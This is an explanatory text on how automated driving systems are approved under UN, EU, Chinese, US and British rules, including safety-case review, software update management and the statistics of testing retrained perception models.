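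Behavioural evidence can suffice for harms frequent enough to measure, such as injury crashes in a large fleet. For rare and severe harms, the maker of an end-to-end system needs either an independent safety layer or far more testing than the maker of a modular system. Finding the cause of a crash is a separate difficulty, and a maker that cannot explain a crash also has trouble showing that its repair will prevent the next one.

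### How an assessor can find a weak case

An assessor rarely has time to check every claim in a case with thousands of documents. A few deep checks reveal more than a quick reading of everything:

1. Choose a severe hazard and follow it from the top claim down to the raw data. Ask to see individual recordings, not only the summary. Missing links and results from an older software release show up quickly.
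2. Compare the stated context with the evidence. If the domain includes wet nights and all the tests took place on dry ones, the claim is too broad.
3. Assume that all the lower claims are true and try to invent a situation in which the higher one is false, like the combination of fog, low grip and speed that defeated the shuttle's limits.
4. Recalculate the numbers that connect the vehicle's target to the component's error rate, and double the most uncertain one. If the target no longer holds, ask what evidence supports that number.
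5. Ask how often the team has used its verification data. A model that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 pedestrians has a 5% chance of a clean result on 3,000. If the team tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a clean result.
6. Take a real incident from another maker, such as the Waymo car in the flooded road, and ask where the case deals with it. If nobody can find the place, the hazard analysis has a gap.
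7. Write down a doubt before reading the maker's list of defeaters, then see whether the list contains it.

After these checks, the assessor can request a physical test of the weakest claim.

### Objections to safety cases

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*, because people asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for about 30 years.

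Recording defeaters is a partial remedy, and it works better if people outside the project raise them. UL 4600 does not guarantee that outsiders will do so. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, unofficial answers by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the maker. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team do the detailed technical assessment. A complete and traceable case could therefore pass the audit even if it relies on a wrong assumption.

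An outside authority is more independent but may lack the staff to review the whole case. If one component in a simulator needs 34 pieces of evidence, a production vehicle with many trained models needs far more, and parts of the case change with each release. The authority can concentrate on severe hazards and on what has changed. The United Kingdom has also raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities would then not have to repeat the assessment for each type of vehicle that uses the system. But according to the British paper, a supplier might withhold information from the vehicle's maker, and it could become unclear who is legally responsible.

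Secrecy is a problem for everyone outside the approval process. UL 4600 does not require the maker to show its safety case to the public or any outside party, and the assessment report covers how far the maker has met the standard without revealing the argument. Makers have legitimate reasons to protect their designs, but they could keep the network and the raw data confidential and still publish the top claims, the numerical targets, the assumptions about traffic and the doubts they have accepted. Outsiders could then compare the assumption of one pedestrian in 100 hours in the shuttle's safety case with what happens on their own streets.

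## Getting an automated driving system approved

Type approval for most vehicle parts rests on fixed tests, such as measuring a car's braking distance. No list of tests covers every situation that an automated driving system (ADS) will meet, so since 2020 the UN and the EU have written rules that have approval authorities rely less on tests and more on auditing the manufacturer's processes and evidence.

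### UN Regulation 157: track tests plus an audit

The UN adopted Regulation 157 in 2020 as the first international approval rule for a Level 3 system. It originally covered passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Germany's vehicle approval authority granted Mercedes-Benz the first approval under the regulation in December 2021.

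The domain is narrow enough for a short list of tests to cover its main events. On a track, the technical service checks whether the car keeps its lane, follows the vehicle ahead, stops for an obstacle and copes with another vehicle cutting in. It also checks how the car responds to a stationary object that comes into view when the vehicle ahead changes lanes. A separate annex requires the authority to audit the maker's safety analysis and safety management system, because track tests cannot show how the maker looked for hazards or what it does when it finds one.

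### The EU rule for fully automated vehicles

In the EU, Regulation 157 covers automated cars with a driver on board, and the European Commission wrote its own rule, Regulation 2022/1426, for vehicles that need no driver. The Commission's rule covers three uses: carrying people or goods in a predefined area, driving between fixed points on a predefined route, and valet parking. According to its recitals, these systems are too complex to assess with performance requirements and tests alone, so the maker must also document that its system is free of unreasonable risk.

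The regulation addresses unforeseen situations through its definition of critical scenarios, which includes "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". It also mentions heavy rain, low sun, human factors and miscommunication. A maker therefore cannot leave out a hazard because it is rare, but someone still has to identify the hazard first.

A company with EU approval for a driverless shuttle may still need a national or local permit before running it as a service, because member states keep the right to regulate how driverless vehicles circulate and how local transport services operate them.

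Authorities also needed help to apply the regulation consistently. The European Commission (2025) published a first interpretation document in early 2024 and an addendum on safety management and remote operation a year later. A second addendum, published about three years after the regulation, covers the basic subjects of the authority's own tests and the operational design domain.

### Valet parking without a series limit

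Until March 2026, makers could sell vehicles approved under the EU rule only in small series, up to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The European Commission then lifted the limit for automated valet parking, because these systems were ready for large-scale production and new UN provisions on steering and braking had removed an obstacle to approving the whole vehicle. The limit still applies to driverless shuttles and trucks.

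The new annex caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its direction of travel. This collision requirement replaces the thresholds for when other fully automated vehicles must avoid a crash. Because it is absolute, it limits the car's speed near anything that blocks the view. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop for somebody who steps out 3 m ahead only if its speed is 16 km/h or less. At 1 m, the limit is less than 8 km/h. Manufacturers can accept such speeds in a car park but not on a city street.

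The maker alone is responsible for compliance, even if the car depends on the car park operator's sensors. If the maker's domain excludes passengers, the system must also make sure no person or animal is inside before the car drives off.

### The legal position of Regulation 185 and GTR 26

The UN's vehicle forum voted for Regulation 185 and GTR 26 on 24 June 2026. The vote established GTR 26, but Regulation 185 has to pass another stage under the 1958 Agreement. According to the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption.

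The regulation should therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027, although UN News reported in June that this would happen about a month after the vote. No authority can grant an approval under the regulation until it is in force. When it takes effect, it will not bind countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it from that date.

Regulation 185 covers vehicles from light four-wheelers to buses and heavy trucks, and any ADS at Level 3 or above. It does not cover driver assistance, including Tesla's supervised system. Alongside it, the forum amended about 90 older regulations so that a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals can comply with the rules on brakes, lights and other equipment. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) summarises the late changes to Regulation 185, which were mostly editorial but also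 affected fallback and data recording.

The guidance document on interpreting the rules will come later. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum could adopt it in March 2027, about two months after the regulation takes effect. So an authority could receive its first application while the guidance is still a draft.

### The application and the audit of the organisation

Approval begins with a description of the system and its domain. The EU's application form, for example, covers the sensors and their positions, the maps, any functions that run outside the vehicle, the acceptance criteria and the conditions in which the system calls a remote operator. The description deserves close reading because the authority will judge safety only within the declared domain.

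The authority then audits the *safety management system*, which is the organisation and processes the maker uses to manage safety from development through use on the road. Among other things, it looks at who is responsible for safety decisions, how the maker trains staff and how information about hazards reaches the people who can act on it. After that, the system must undergo periodic independent audits, both internal and external. The crash in Tempe shows why the organisation matters, since the NTSB faulted Uber's oversight of its operators as well as the design of the car.

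An audit of this kind fails if it checks only that documents exist. Two proposals for the guidance document, discussed in July 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would bring the audit closer to such a check. One would remove the expectation that the maker actively develops its staff's competence, leaving auditors to check only that the maker has training plans and maintains them. The other would remove the word "effective" from a passage on communication channels. These changes would make it easier for auditors in different countries to reach the same answers, but a maker could pass with a training plan that nobody follows. An auditor can find out more by choosing a real incident and tracing who learned of it, when, and what they changed.

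### Test environments, safety case and confirmatory tests

Before relying on test results, the authority assesses the simulators, tracks and road tests that produced them. It can ask for demonstrations or additional testing. If it finds that a simulator overstates how well sensors perform, every claim in the safety case that depends on that simulator loses support, so it makes sense to assess simulators early.

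The review of the safety case is the central step. The maker needs a case for each feature, such as motorway driving or parking. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the authority also audits the maker's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

Regulation 185 does not always make clear what the reviewer has to check. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the United Kingdom found some requirements with no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions with no matching requirement. An authority could grant approval without ever checking a requirement that has no assessment provision. Where a provision has no matching requirement, the maker could dispute the authority's right to ask for the evidence. The UK asked the working group whether to align the assessment chapter with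 the requirements, simplify it or remove it.

Confirmatory tests let the authority compare the maker's claims with the behaviour of a real vehicle. Proposals from the European Commission and SAE differ on how freely the assessor may choose the tests. Even if the assessor chooses freely, the tests cover only a few situations, so they are better suited to exposing a weak claim than to establishing that the vehicle is safe.

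### The certificate and the duties after it

If the evidence is sufficient, the authority grants the approval, and other countries that apply the regulation must accept it. The maker must keep monitoring its vehicles, report safety-relevant events and maintain its safety management system. Software changes that affect the approval need a separate procedure.

Each vehicle also needs a data storage system that records safety-relevant information about the ADS. Investigators must be able to read the data through an electronic interface, in standard formats, and the manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation. Without this record, it can be hard to tell even whether the ADS or a human was driving.

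### Where the rules address unforeseen situations

The UN rules protect against unforeseen situations through several general provisions rather than a single one. The invented shuttle from earlier sections shows how these provisions work together. Its declared domain set a limit on rainfall but did not mention standing water in an underpass.

| Provision | Effect on the flooded underpass | How it can fail |
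|---|---|---|
| Description of the domain | Makes the maker state weather and road conditions | The limit on rain says nothing about water already on the road |
| Duty to detect and respond to relevant objects and events | Applies to deep water whether or not the maker listed it | Nobody tests it unless somebody thinks of it |
| Scenario analysis of foreseeable conditions | Should include flooding after a cloudburst | The maker may consider flooding too unlikely in this town |
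| Fallback at the edge of the domain | Stops the shuttle before it reaches the water | The shuttle has to recognise that it is leaving its domain |
| Monitoring and reporting | Adds the hazard to the safety case after the first event | Somebody may already have been hurt |

Before approval, the general duty to respond to relevant events has more legal than practical force, because it produces evidence only once somebody has turned it into a test scenario. The duty matters more after an incident. If the incident involved a flood, for example, the maker cannot defend itself by pointing out that no test included one.

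The rules include some lists to help makers think of scenarios. One annex describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, according to session reports published by GlobalAutoRegs. When the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user", some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. The working group agreed to revisit the definition. A broad definition protects against omissions, but makers also need to know where their duties end.

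Regulators have already noticed that fleet-wide failures are a gap in the rules. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for such failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United Kingdom suggested considering requirements for what an ADS does when the remote support it expects is unavailable. Both would have been relevant to the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars waited for answers from remote workers.

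### The dispute over qualitative requirements

Carmakers and consumer advocates both object to the lack of measurable criteria in the UN rules, but they want different remedies.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, supports adopting the GTR but objects to much of its wording. It says the requirement to perform at the level of a careful driver "lacks objective measurement criteria". It considers the rule that an ADS shall not cause collisions unachievable, because sensors can be blocked, other people behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. It also notes that traffic laws often call for judgement. It finds the simulation requirements too prescriptive, since they extend to the qualifications of individual staff, but also objects that no threshold defines when validation is sufficient.

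The objection about collisions is weaker than it looks, because much depends on what counts as causing a collision. If another car cuts in so closely that no driver could have avoided the crash, few people would say that the ADS caused it. The Alliance would rather base such rules on the absence of unreasonable risk, but this is no easier to measure. Its objection to open-ended validation is stronger. A maker that doesn't know how much evidence is enough cannot plan its testing, and two authorities may require very different amounts.

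The Alliance would like objective performance metrics based on scenarios, which would make compliance predictable but bring back some of the weakness of fixed tests. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, supports the GTR's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

Consumer Reports wants measurable criteria and independent review, and it wants vehicles to keep meeting existing standards even if their makers submit a safety case. In its 2024 survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" to show that an automated vehicle detects people, objects and other vehicles as well as a human would. Such a test would set a useful minimum, but it would show little about how well the vehicle detects objects that aren't in the test.

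Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need common notions of safety and risk to set mutual expectations. This agreement has to come before measurement, and the EU and UN texts show that it is difficult to reach, since they define unreasonable risk by comparing the system with different human drivers.

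Whether qualitative rules can work depends largely on the legal system. Under type approval, an examiner can question an argument, ask for more evidence and refuse the certificate. Under self-certification, the maker has to decide for itself whether its vehicle complies, so it needs a standard it can test the vehicle against. The UN's approach therefore suits Europe and Japan better than the United States, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the examiner.

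### Differences between approval authorities

Two authorities that use different driver models from Regulation 157 would judge the simulated cut-in with a 9 m gap differently. If the manufacturer applies to the more lenient authority and gets approval, the other country generally has to accept it.

The draft of Regulation 185 sets competence requirements for approval authorities. Switzerland asked whether these also apply to authorities that only receive approvals from elsewhere. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom answered that they apply only to authorities that grant approvals. This spares small countries the cost of employing specialists, but a country without specialists will find it hard to challenge a poor approval.

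UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, offers one way to compare standards beforehand. Under guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an authority shares information with the other authorities at least 14 days before it grants its first approval, and again whenever it changes its assessment methods or criteria. The others have 14 days to comment, which is far too short to review a complete safety case but long enough to notice that an authority plans to accept the more lenient driver model.

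Authorities and industry also disagree about whether the same authority should certify a maker's management system and approve its vehicle. A maker can obtain the two from different authorities, but a proposal before the UN working party would require a single authority to issue both. GlobalAutoRegs reports that three industry associations replied that makers would then need two or three approvals of the same management system. The associations would rather let authorities agree to use each other's certificates. The advantage of a single authority is that the people examining the vehicle already know the weaknesses of the organisation that built it.

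Differences in traffic rules between countries are a separate problem for mutual recognition. In its comments on draft approval rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) said that an audit alone is not enough to verify that a vehicle complies with another country's traffic rules. It wants authorities to check this in real driving in the countries concerned, and to test physically whether a vehicle recognises that it has crossed a border. It also noted that the draft required anticipatory driving but did not explicitly include it in the assessment.

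The UN is trying to reduce such differences while the first applications come in. A workshop on applying the new rules, co-chaired by Canada, France and Japan, first met on 15 October 2026 and will continue until November 2028. A second working group begins on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at least two rounds of amendments are planned. The list of topics includes mutual recognition of safety management systems.

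### Approving the driving system separately

A company that develops driving systems may supply several car makers. Under the British idea of approving the system separately from the vehicle, the company could get its system approved as a *separate technical unit*, as makers of lights and tyres already do with their products.

The comparison with tyres is limited because the safety of a driving system depends on the vehicle it is fitted to. Suppose a supplier tests its system on a car that brakes at 7 m/s² and stops from 60 km/h in 20 m once the brakes act. A loaded van that brakes at 5.5 m/s² needs 25 m. If the system plans its speed and distances for the car, the van hits obstacles that the car would have avoided. The sensors may also sit at a different height on the van's roof and no longer detect a child close to the bumper.

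The British paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, acknowledges that the requirements are difficult to divide between supplier and vehicle maker. It proposes a flexible approach in which the two share safety management duties and validation is still done in vehicles. For this to work, the separate approval would have to state the conditions for installing the system, such as minimum braking and exact sensor positions, and the vehicle maker would have to show that its vehicle meets them. The supplier would also need reports from vehicles on the road, since the same fault could affect every brand that uses its system.

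### Rules about AI in vehicles

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes few direct duties on car makers for the AI in their vehicles, because it exempts products covered by the type approval rules from most of its requirements for high-risk AI. Instead, it requires the Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules, including rules under the article on which Regulation 2022/1426 is based. The requirements concern risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of them have a counterpart in vehicle safety practice. The human oversight requirement would need some adaptation for a vehicle that has no driver.

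The UN has no binding requirements specifically for trained models. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an *AI management system*, which authorities would audit alongside the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover how a maker handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors the results in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the Dutch paper presents this as a way to avoid AI tests for each product and new approvals for each model update.

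Such an audit could find problems that a driving test misses. An auditor who asked how the shuttle's maker labels its test recordings might have noticed the flaw in its safety case. But only the comparison with a thermal camera could show how many pedestrians the model had missed. An AI management system can therefore supplement, but not replace, evidence about the model.

The Dutch aim of avoiding new approvals also needs to be reconciled with the work of the UN's informal group on AI. According to a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining creates a new version, which needs renewed validation, verification and assessment before a controlled update. The two positions could be compatible if the maker did this work for every version and the authority stepped in only for significant changes. Defining a significant change would be difficult, since even a little retraining can have unintended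 effects.

The group is preparing a reference document on AI for June 2027. On 14 December 2026 it is due to discuss whether the document's risk management chapter should include human oversight and controllability, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### China: a national standard with more fixed rules

China published its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. It takes effect for new types on 1 July 2027 and for all types a year later. China based it on the draft GTR but added more detailed provisions.

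The UN rules leave more decisions about stopping to the manufacturer than the Chinese standard does. Under the Chinese standard, if the human at Level 3 does not take over, the vehicle must be capable of changing lanes and must aim for the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Afterwards the system must stay off until somebody restarts the vehicle. In September 2026 Canada was still proposing to clarify the UN rules with examples of where a vehicle might stop.

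A fixed requirement that vehicles can reach the roadside is easy to test and addresses a real danger, as shown by the Baidu cars that stood in the middle lanes of Wuhan's ring roads. It may also require more sensors and backup equipment than a slow shuttle needs. The UN's approach lets the maker of a shuttle that travels at 20 km/h argue that stopping in its lane is acceptable, and the authority must then judge that argument.

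### The United States: self-certification and exemptions

The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not turn GTR 26 into national regulations.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and will accept comments for a year. Possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and driving through roadworks. Manufacturers can ignore the guidance without breaking any rule, but NHTSA can still order recalls.

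NHTSA has more control before release when a vehicle does not meet an existing standard, for example because it has no brake pedal, since the maker then needs an exemption to sell it. In the past, NHTSA set any conditions on an exemption once, for the vehicle's whole life. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new approach, in which an exemption comes with an operational authorisation that the agency can change later. A maker might start with slow driving in one district and receive permission for higher speeds once the system has developed. This amounts to approval in stages, but only for vehicles that need an exemption, and an ordinary car with an ADS added may not need one.

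NHTSA has also begun work on performance requirements for automated driving. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority and replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before new members take office in January 2027. Consumer Reports wants states and cities to keep their powers. In its 2024 survey, 52% of adults agreed that local government should decide whether and how automated vehicles may use the roads.

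### Great Britain: authorisation on top of type approval

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a national decision to type approval. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it. Ministers must set safety principles for this test. These principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

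The act also requires each authorised vehicle to have a company that is responsible for how it drives. A person who sits at the controls while the system drives is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences. Vehicles that travel without such a person need a licensed operator. A company can commit a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information about safety. This offence may do more to reveal doubts about safety than another technical requirement would, because the authority depends on the maker for most of its evidence. The government planned to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

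| Regime | Who decides before use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval authority, with mutual recognition | Expected to enter into force at the end of January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval authority, while member states control operation | In force, with unlimited series only for valet parking |
| China, GB 44721:2026 | National authorities | Applies to new types from July 2027 |
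| United States | The maker, or NHTSA if the vehicle needs an exemption | No federal ADS standard, voluntary guidance in preparation |
| Great Britain | Approval authority, then the government | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |

A maker that wants to sell one system in all these markets can reuse much of its evidence, such as scenario results and hazard analysis, but the same evidence may not lead to approval everywhere. The shuttle that is allowed to stop in its lane under a European approval could fail the Chinese standard. In Britain, its maker would also have to name the company that is responsible for how it drives.

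## Approving software changes

An approval authority examines one version of a driving system, and the maker may replace that version within weeks. Type approval was designed for products that stay the same. Under the revised 1958 Agreement, in the text the European Commission (2015) put forward, the maker certifies that every unit it sells is identical to the approved type. This works for a brake disc, which changes only through wear, but a car with updatable software can match the approved type when sold and drive differently a year later.

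Cars already on the road also come under a different body of law. In slides for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) distinguished type approval law, under which an authority extends an approval or grants a new one, from registration law, which governs vehicles in use. One open point was harmonising national laws so that updates affecting an approval could reach registered cars. Work on this continues, and a UN action plan of November 2025, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, notes that makers have to show compliance at several points, not only when a vehicle comes to market.

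### What Regulation 156 requires

UN Regulation 156, on software updates, has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021). It covers the maker's organisation as well as the vehicle. The maker needs a certified *software update management system*, the processes it uses to prepare, check, record and distribute updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate. Existing vehicle approvals stay valid if the certificate expires.

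The 2021 text of UN R156, as copied in Glama's *un-r156.json*, requires the maker to record each update's purpose, the hardware and software configuration before and after it, the vehicles that will receive it, and whether the update is compatible with their last known configuration. The maker must also record which approved systems the update may affect, whether it asked an authority for approval, and that the update passed verification and validation.

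To install an update, the car must have enough power to finish it and must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state if the installation fails. If installing while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must prevent the car from being driven during the installation. If a sensor needs recalibration afterwards, a skilled person must be present or in control of the process.

Before installation, the maker must be able to tell the user what the update is for, which functions it changes, how long it takes and what will not work during installation. The regulation's definition of a user includes the maker's own employees. A company that makes and operates driverless taxis can therefore meet this duty by informing its own employees, without telling passengers or other road users.

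### The RXSWIN

The *RXSWIN* is an identifier that ties software to the approval it affects. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so an R157SWIN covers the software relevant to a lane-keeping approval under Regulation 157. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register of software versions for each identifier, with checksums that reveal any alteration.

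The maker has to change the RXSWIN only if new software leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. Two shuttles with the same RXSWIN can therefore run different camera models if the maker decided that retraining did not affect the approval. To find out which model a shuttle is running, an inspector needs the software version and the checksum as well.

The identifier was optional at first. In November 2025, UN members adopted amendments (by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs) that make it mandatory for updates after registration. Members are still working out the details. One interpretation, in a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, is that the new rule requires an RXSWIN for every approval that the maker assesses during an update, unless the maker plans no updates for that system. OICA, the international association of carmakers, doubts the value of writing RXSWIN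 provisions into every regulation and warns of circular references, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026).

### What ISO 24089 adds

Regulation 156 lists what a maker must be able to do, and ISO 24089, an international standard from 2023, describes the engineering work this requires. The standard covers the organisation, the individual project, the servers that send updates, the vehicle, the update package and the *campaign* that distributes the package to the fleet. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, calls it the closest standard to Regulation 156. The UN's interpretation document maps the regulation's requirements to it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). A maker that follows ISO 24089 should know which software each car has and whether each installation succeeded. The standard does not specify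 how well a retrained model must perform.

### Three updates to one shuttle

Under Regulation 156, the maker must check before each release whether the update affects an approved system, or a parameter that the authority used to approve it. The maker must also check whether the update adds, alters or enables a function, whether entries in the approval documents would have to change, whether the old test results no longer cover the vehicle, and whether the update could affect another system that the vehicle needs for safe operation.

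If a change affects the vehicle's technical performance or the required documents, the maker notifies the authority. The authority may decide that the existing approval still covers the vehicle, or ask the technical service for a further test report. The authority then confirms, extends or refuses the approval. An *extension* adds the changed version to the existing approval. The maker needs a new approval if the vehicle no longer fits the definition of the approved type. For driver assistance, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) defines a type as vehicles that share essential aspects such as the system's characteristics and design.

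The table applies these questions to three updates for the invented shuttle.

| | Corrected stop line in the map | Retrained camera model | Top speed raised from 60 to 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved function affected? | Yes, the shuttle uses the map to stop | Yes | Yes |
| Approval documents affected? | No, if they describe how the maker maintains the map | The description may still be correct, but the test results are from the old model | Yes, including the operating domain |
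| Likely outcome | The maker records the update and releases it | The authority confirms or extends the approval | Extension, or a new approval if the type changes |
| Evidence | Survey of the junction, simulated approaches | Comparison of both models, fresh test data, staged release | New hazard analysis, tests up to 80 km/h |

The map counts as software because the regulation's definition includes digital data. The correction is simple as long as the map still covers the same streets. If the same package also adds a street, the maker has to treat it as an expansion of the operating domain.

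The higher speed clearly needs the authority's approval. On the most slippery permitted surface, the shuttle would need 73 m to stop instead of 43 m. The claim in the safety case is that the camera model detects pedestrians at 50 m, and the 3,000 test recordings support only that distance. The permitted visibility of 40 m would also have to change.

The retrained model is the hardest of the three to classify. A maker could argue that the old results still cover the vehicle because the new model does at least as well on the same tests. A stricter authority would reply that the old results describe a component no longer in the shuttle. The stricter reading is more convincing for a trained model, because two models with similar scores can make different errors.

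In all three cases the maker classifies the update first, and the authority may never hear of an update that the maker considers irrelevant to the approval. An assessor can check these decisions by picking several such updates from the maker's records and classifying them again. The assessor can also check the records against the software versions installed in a few cars on the road.

### Why retraining needs broad tests

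In a hand-written program, an engineer can often trace which functions depend on a changed line and focus the tests on them. Retraining a model, however, adjusts many parameters that it uses for everything it recognises, so adding pictures of flooded roads to the training data can change how it responds to pedestrians.

Suppose the shuttle's maker runs both camera models on recordings of 100,000 pedestrians.

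| | New model detects | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model detects | 99,850 | 50 |
| Old model misses | 70 | 30 |

Total misses fall from 100 to 80, but this improvement is uncertain because two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time. The new model also misses 50 people whom the old one detected. If the old model detected all 400 wheelchair users in the recordings, and 12 of them are among those 50, then the new model misses 3% of wheelchair users. That is thirty times the miss rate the safety case allows, even though total misses fall.

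Retraining a model can also make components that the maker left unchanged less reliable. An out-of-distribution detector that compares the model's internal representation of an input with its representations of the training data needs a new threshold, because retraining alters those representations. Prediction regions calibrated on the old model's errors may be too small for the new model. Regulation 156 requires a process for identifying such dependencies between systems, but the maker has to know that they exist.

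Small losses can also build up across releases. If each release misses 3% more pedestrians than the one before, each increase may look like measurement noise, but after 20 releases the miss rate is 81% higher. The maker should therefore compare each release with the version that the authority approved, as well as with its predecessor.

### Regression suites, replay and shadow running

A *regression suite* is a set of tests that every release has to pass. It typically includes past incidents and the scenarios the safety case relies on. The maker should run the whole suite on a retrained model, since it cannot tell in advance which tests the change affects. A suite becomes less informative with use, because developers learn what it contains and adjust the software until it passes. An assessor can ask how many of the tests the developers have never seen and when the maker last replaced any of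 them.

Replaying recorded drives through the old and new software reveals differences that nobody wrote a test for. Suppose the two versions plan noticeably different speeds or paths at 3,000 moments in a million kilometres. If engineers review 300 of these at random and find no dangerous changes, the upper bound on dangerous changes is still 1% of the 3,000, or 30 per million kilometres. They therefore need to review all 3,000, or at least every large difference. Replay comparisons cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make.

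In *shadow running*, the new version runs in cars on the road and receives live sensor data, but cannot steer or brake. This tests it in current traffic, including situations missing from the recordings, and on the production computer, where timing problems can show up. The car needs enough spare computing power to run both versions.

Both methods are open-loop, so the traffic does not respond to what the new version would have done. The maker can count disagreements this way but has to recreate them in a closed-loop simulator or on a track to find out how they would have ended.

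### Staged release and rollback

A *staged release* gives the new version to a few cars first. Suppose a fleet of 2,000 cars drives 600,000 km a day, and a faulty release would cause one injury crash per 100,000 km. It would cause six crashes a day if it went to every car, but only about one every 17 days in a first stage of 20 cars.

The first stage can reveal only frequent problems. If cars in this fleet normally brake hard once per 1,000 km, the 20 cars should do so about 18 times in three days. The maker might decide beforehand to stop the release at 27 or more. With this rule, it would stop a version whose rate of hard braking hasn't changed about 3% of the time, and miss one whose rate has doubled about 5% of the time. If a type of crash occurs once per million kilometres, the same 20 cars would have to drive for more than five months to have one on average.

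Counting hard-braking events can make a more dangerous version look safer, because a version that fails to detect some pedestrians brakes less often. The maker therefore needs an independent check of what the cars failed to react to. The 20 cars should also drive in the same mix of conditions as the fleet, including at night and in rain.

If the stage reveals a fault, the maker can *roll back* to the previous version. Regulation 156 requires this ability, or a safe state, only after a failed or interrupted installation, so the maker has to plan separately for a harmful version that installs correctly. The old software may no longer work with a new map or a recalibrated sensor, so the maker should test the rollback before the release. If the update repaired a serious hazard, rolling back restores it, and restricting the operating domain or suspending the service may be safer.

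### How much earlier mileage can count

Testing and staging still leave a new version with few kilometres of its own. Suppose the old version drove n₁ km and the new one n₂ km, both without a serious crash, and the new version is at most r times as dangerous as the old. By the same reasoning as for the zero-failure bound, the 95% upper bound on the new version's crash rate is

3 / (n₂ + n₁/r)

Each old kilometre therefore counts as 1/r of a new one. With 30 million old kilometres and 1 million new ones, the results are:

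| Assumption about the new version | Upper bound on serious crashes |
|---|---|
| No more dangerous than the old one (r = 1) | One per 10.3 million km |
| At most twice as dangerous (r = 2) | One per 5.3 million km |
| At most ten times as dangerous (r = 10) | One per 1.3 million km |
| No limit | One per 0.33 million km |

The bound depends mainly on r, and r is hard to justify. A maker might point to 40 earlier releases, none of which doubled the crash rate. By the zero-failure rule, the chance that the next release doubles it is at most 7.5%. But this assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones, and 40 map corrections are weak evidence about a retrained camera model. Fleet data can also reveal a doubling only for events frequent enough for their rate to be measured, which excludes the most serious crashes.

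The argument for counting none of the old version's mileage is stronger than it first appears. Suppose replay shows that both versions drive alike over 98% of the distance, and the new version has driven a million kilometres, including 20,000 km in situations where it behaves differently. If it had no crash in those situations, the upper bound on its crash rate there is 3 per 20,000 km. Multiplying by the 2% share gives 3 per million kilometres of all driving, which is the same bound as without any old mileage. A smaller share would give the same result, because a small part of the driving can contain almost all of the crashes.

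The maker can improve on this by deliberately testing the changed situations. Suppose one arises every 1,000 km, and the new version handles 30,000 of them in closed-loop simulation without a failure. The old record covers the unchanged driving. If each bound has 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95% confidence, and the total is at most one serious crash per 4.1 million km. This is about twelve times better than starting from zero, but it assumes that the simulator is faithful and that replay has found every kind of changed situation.

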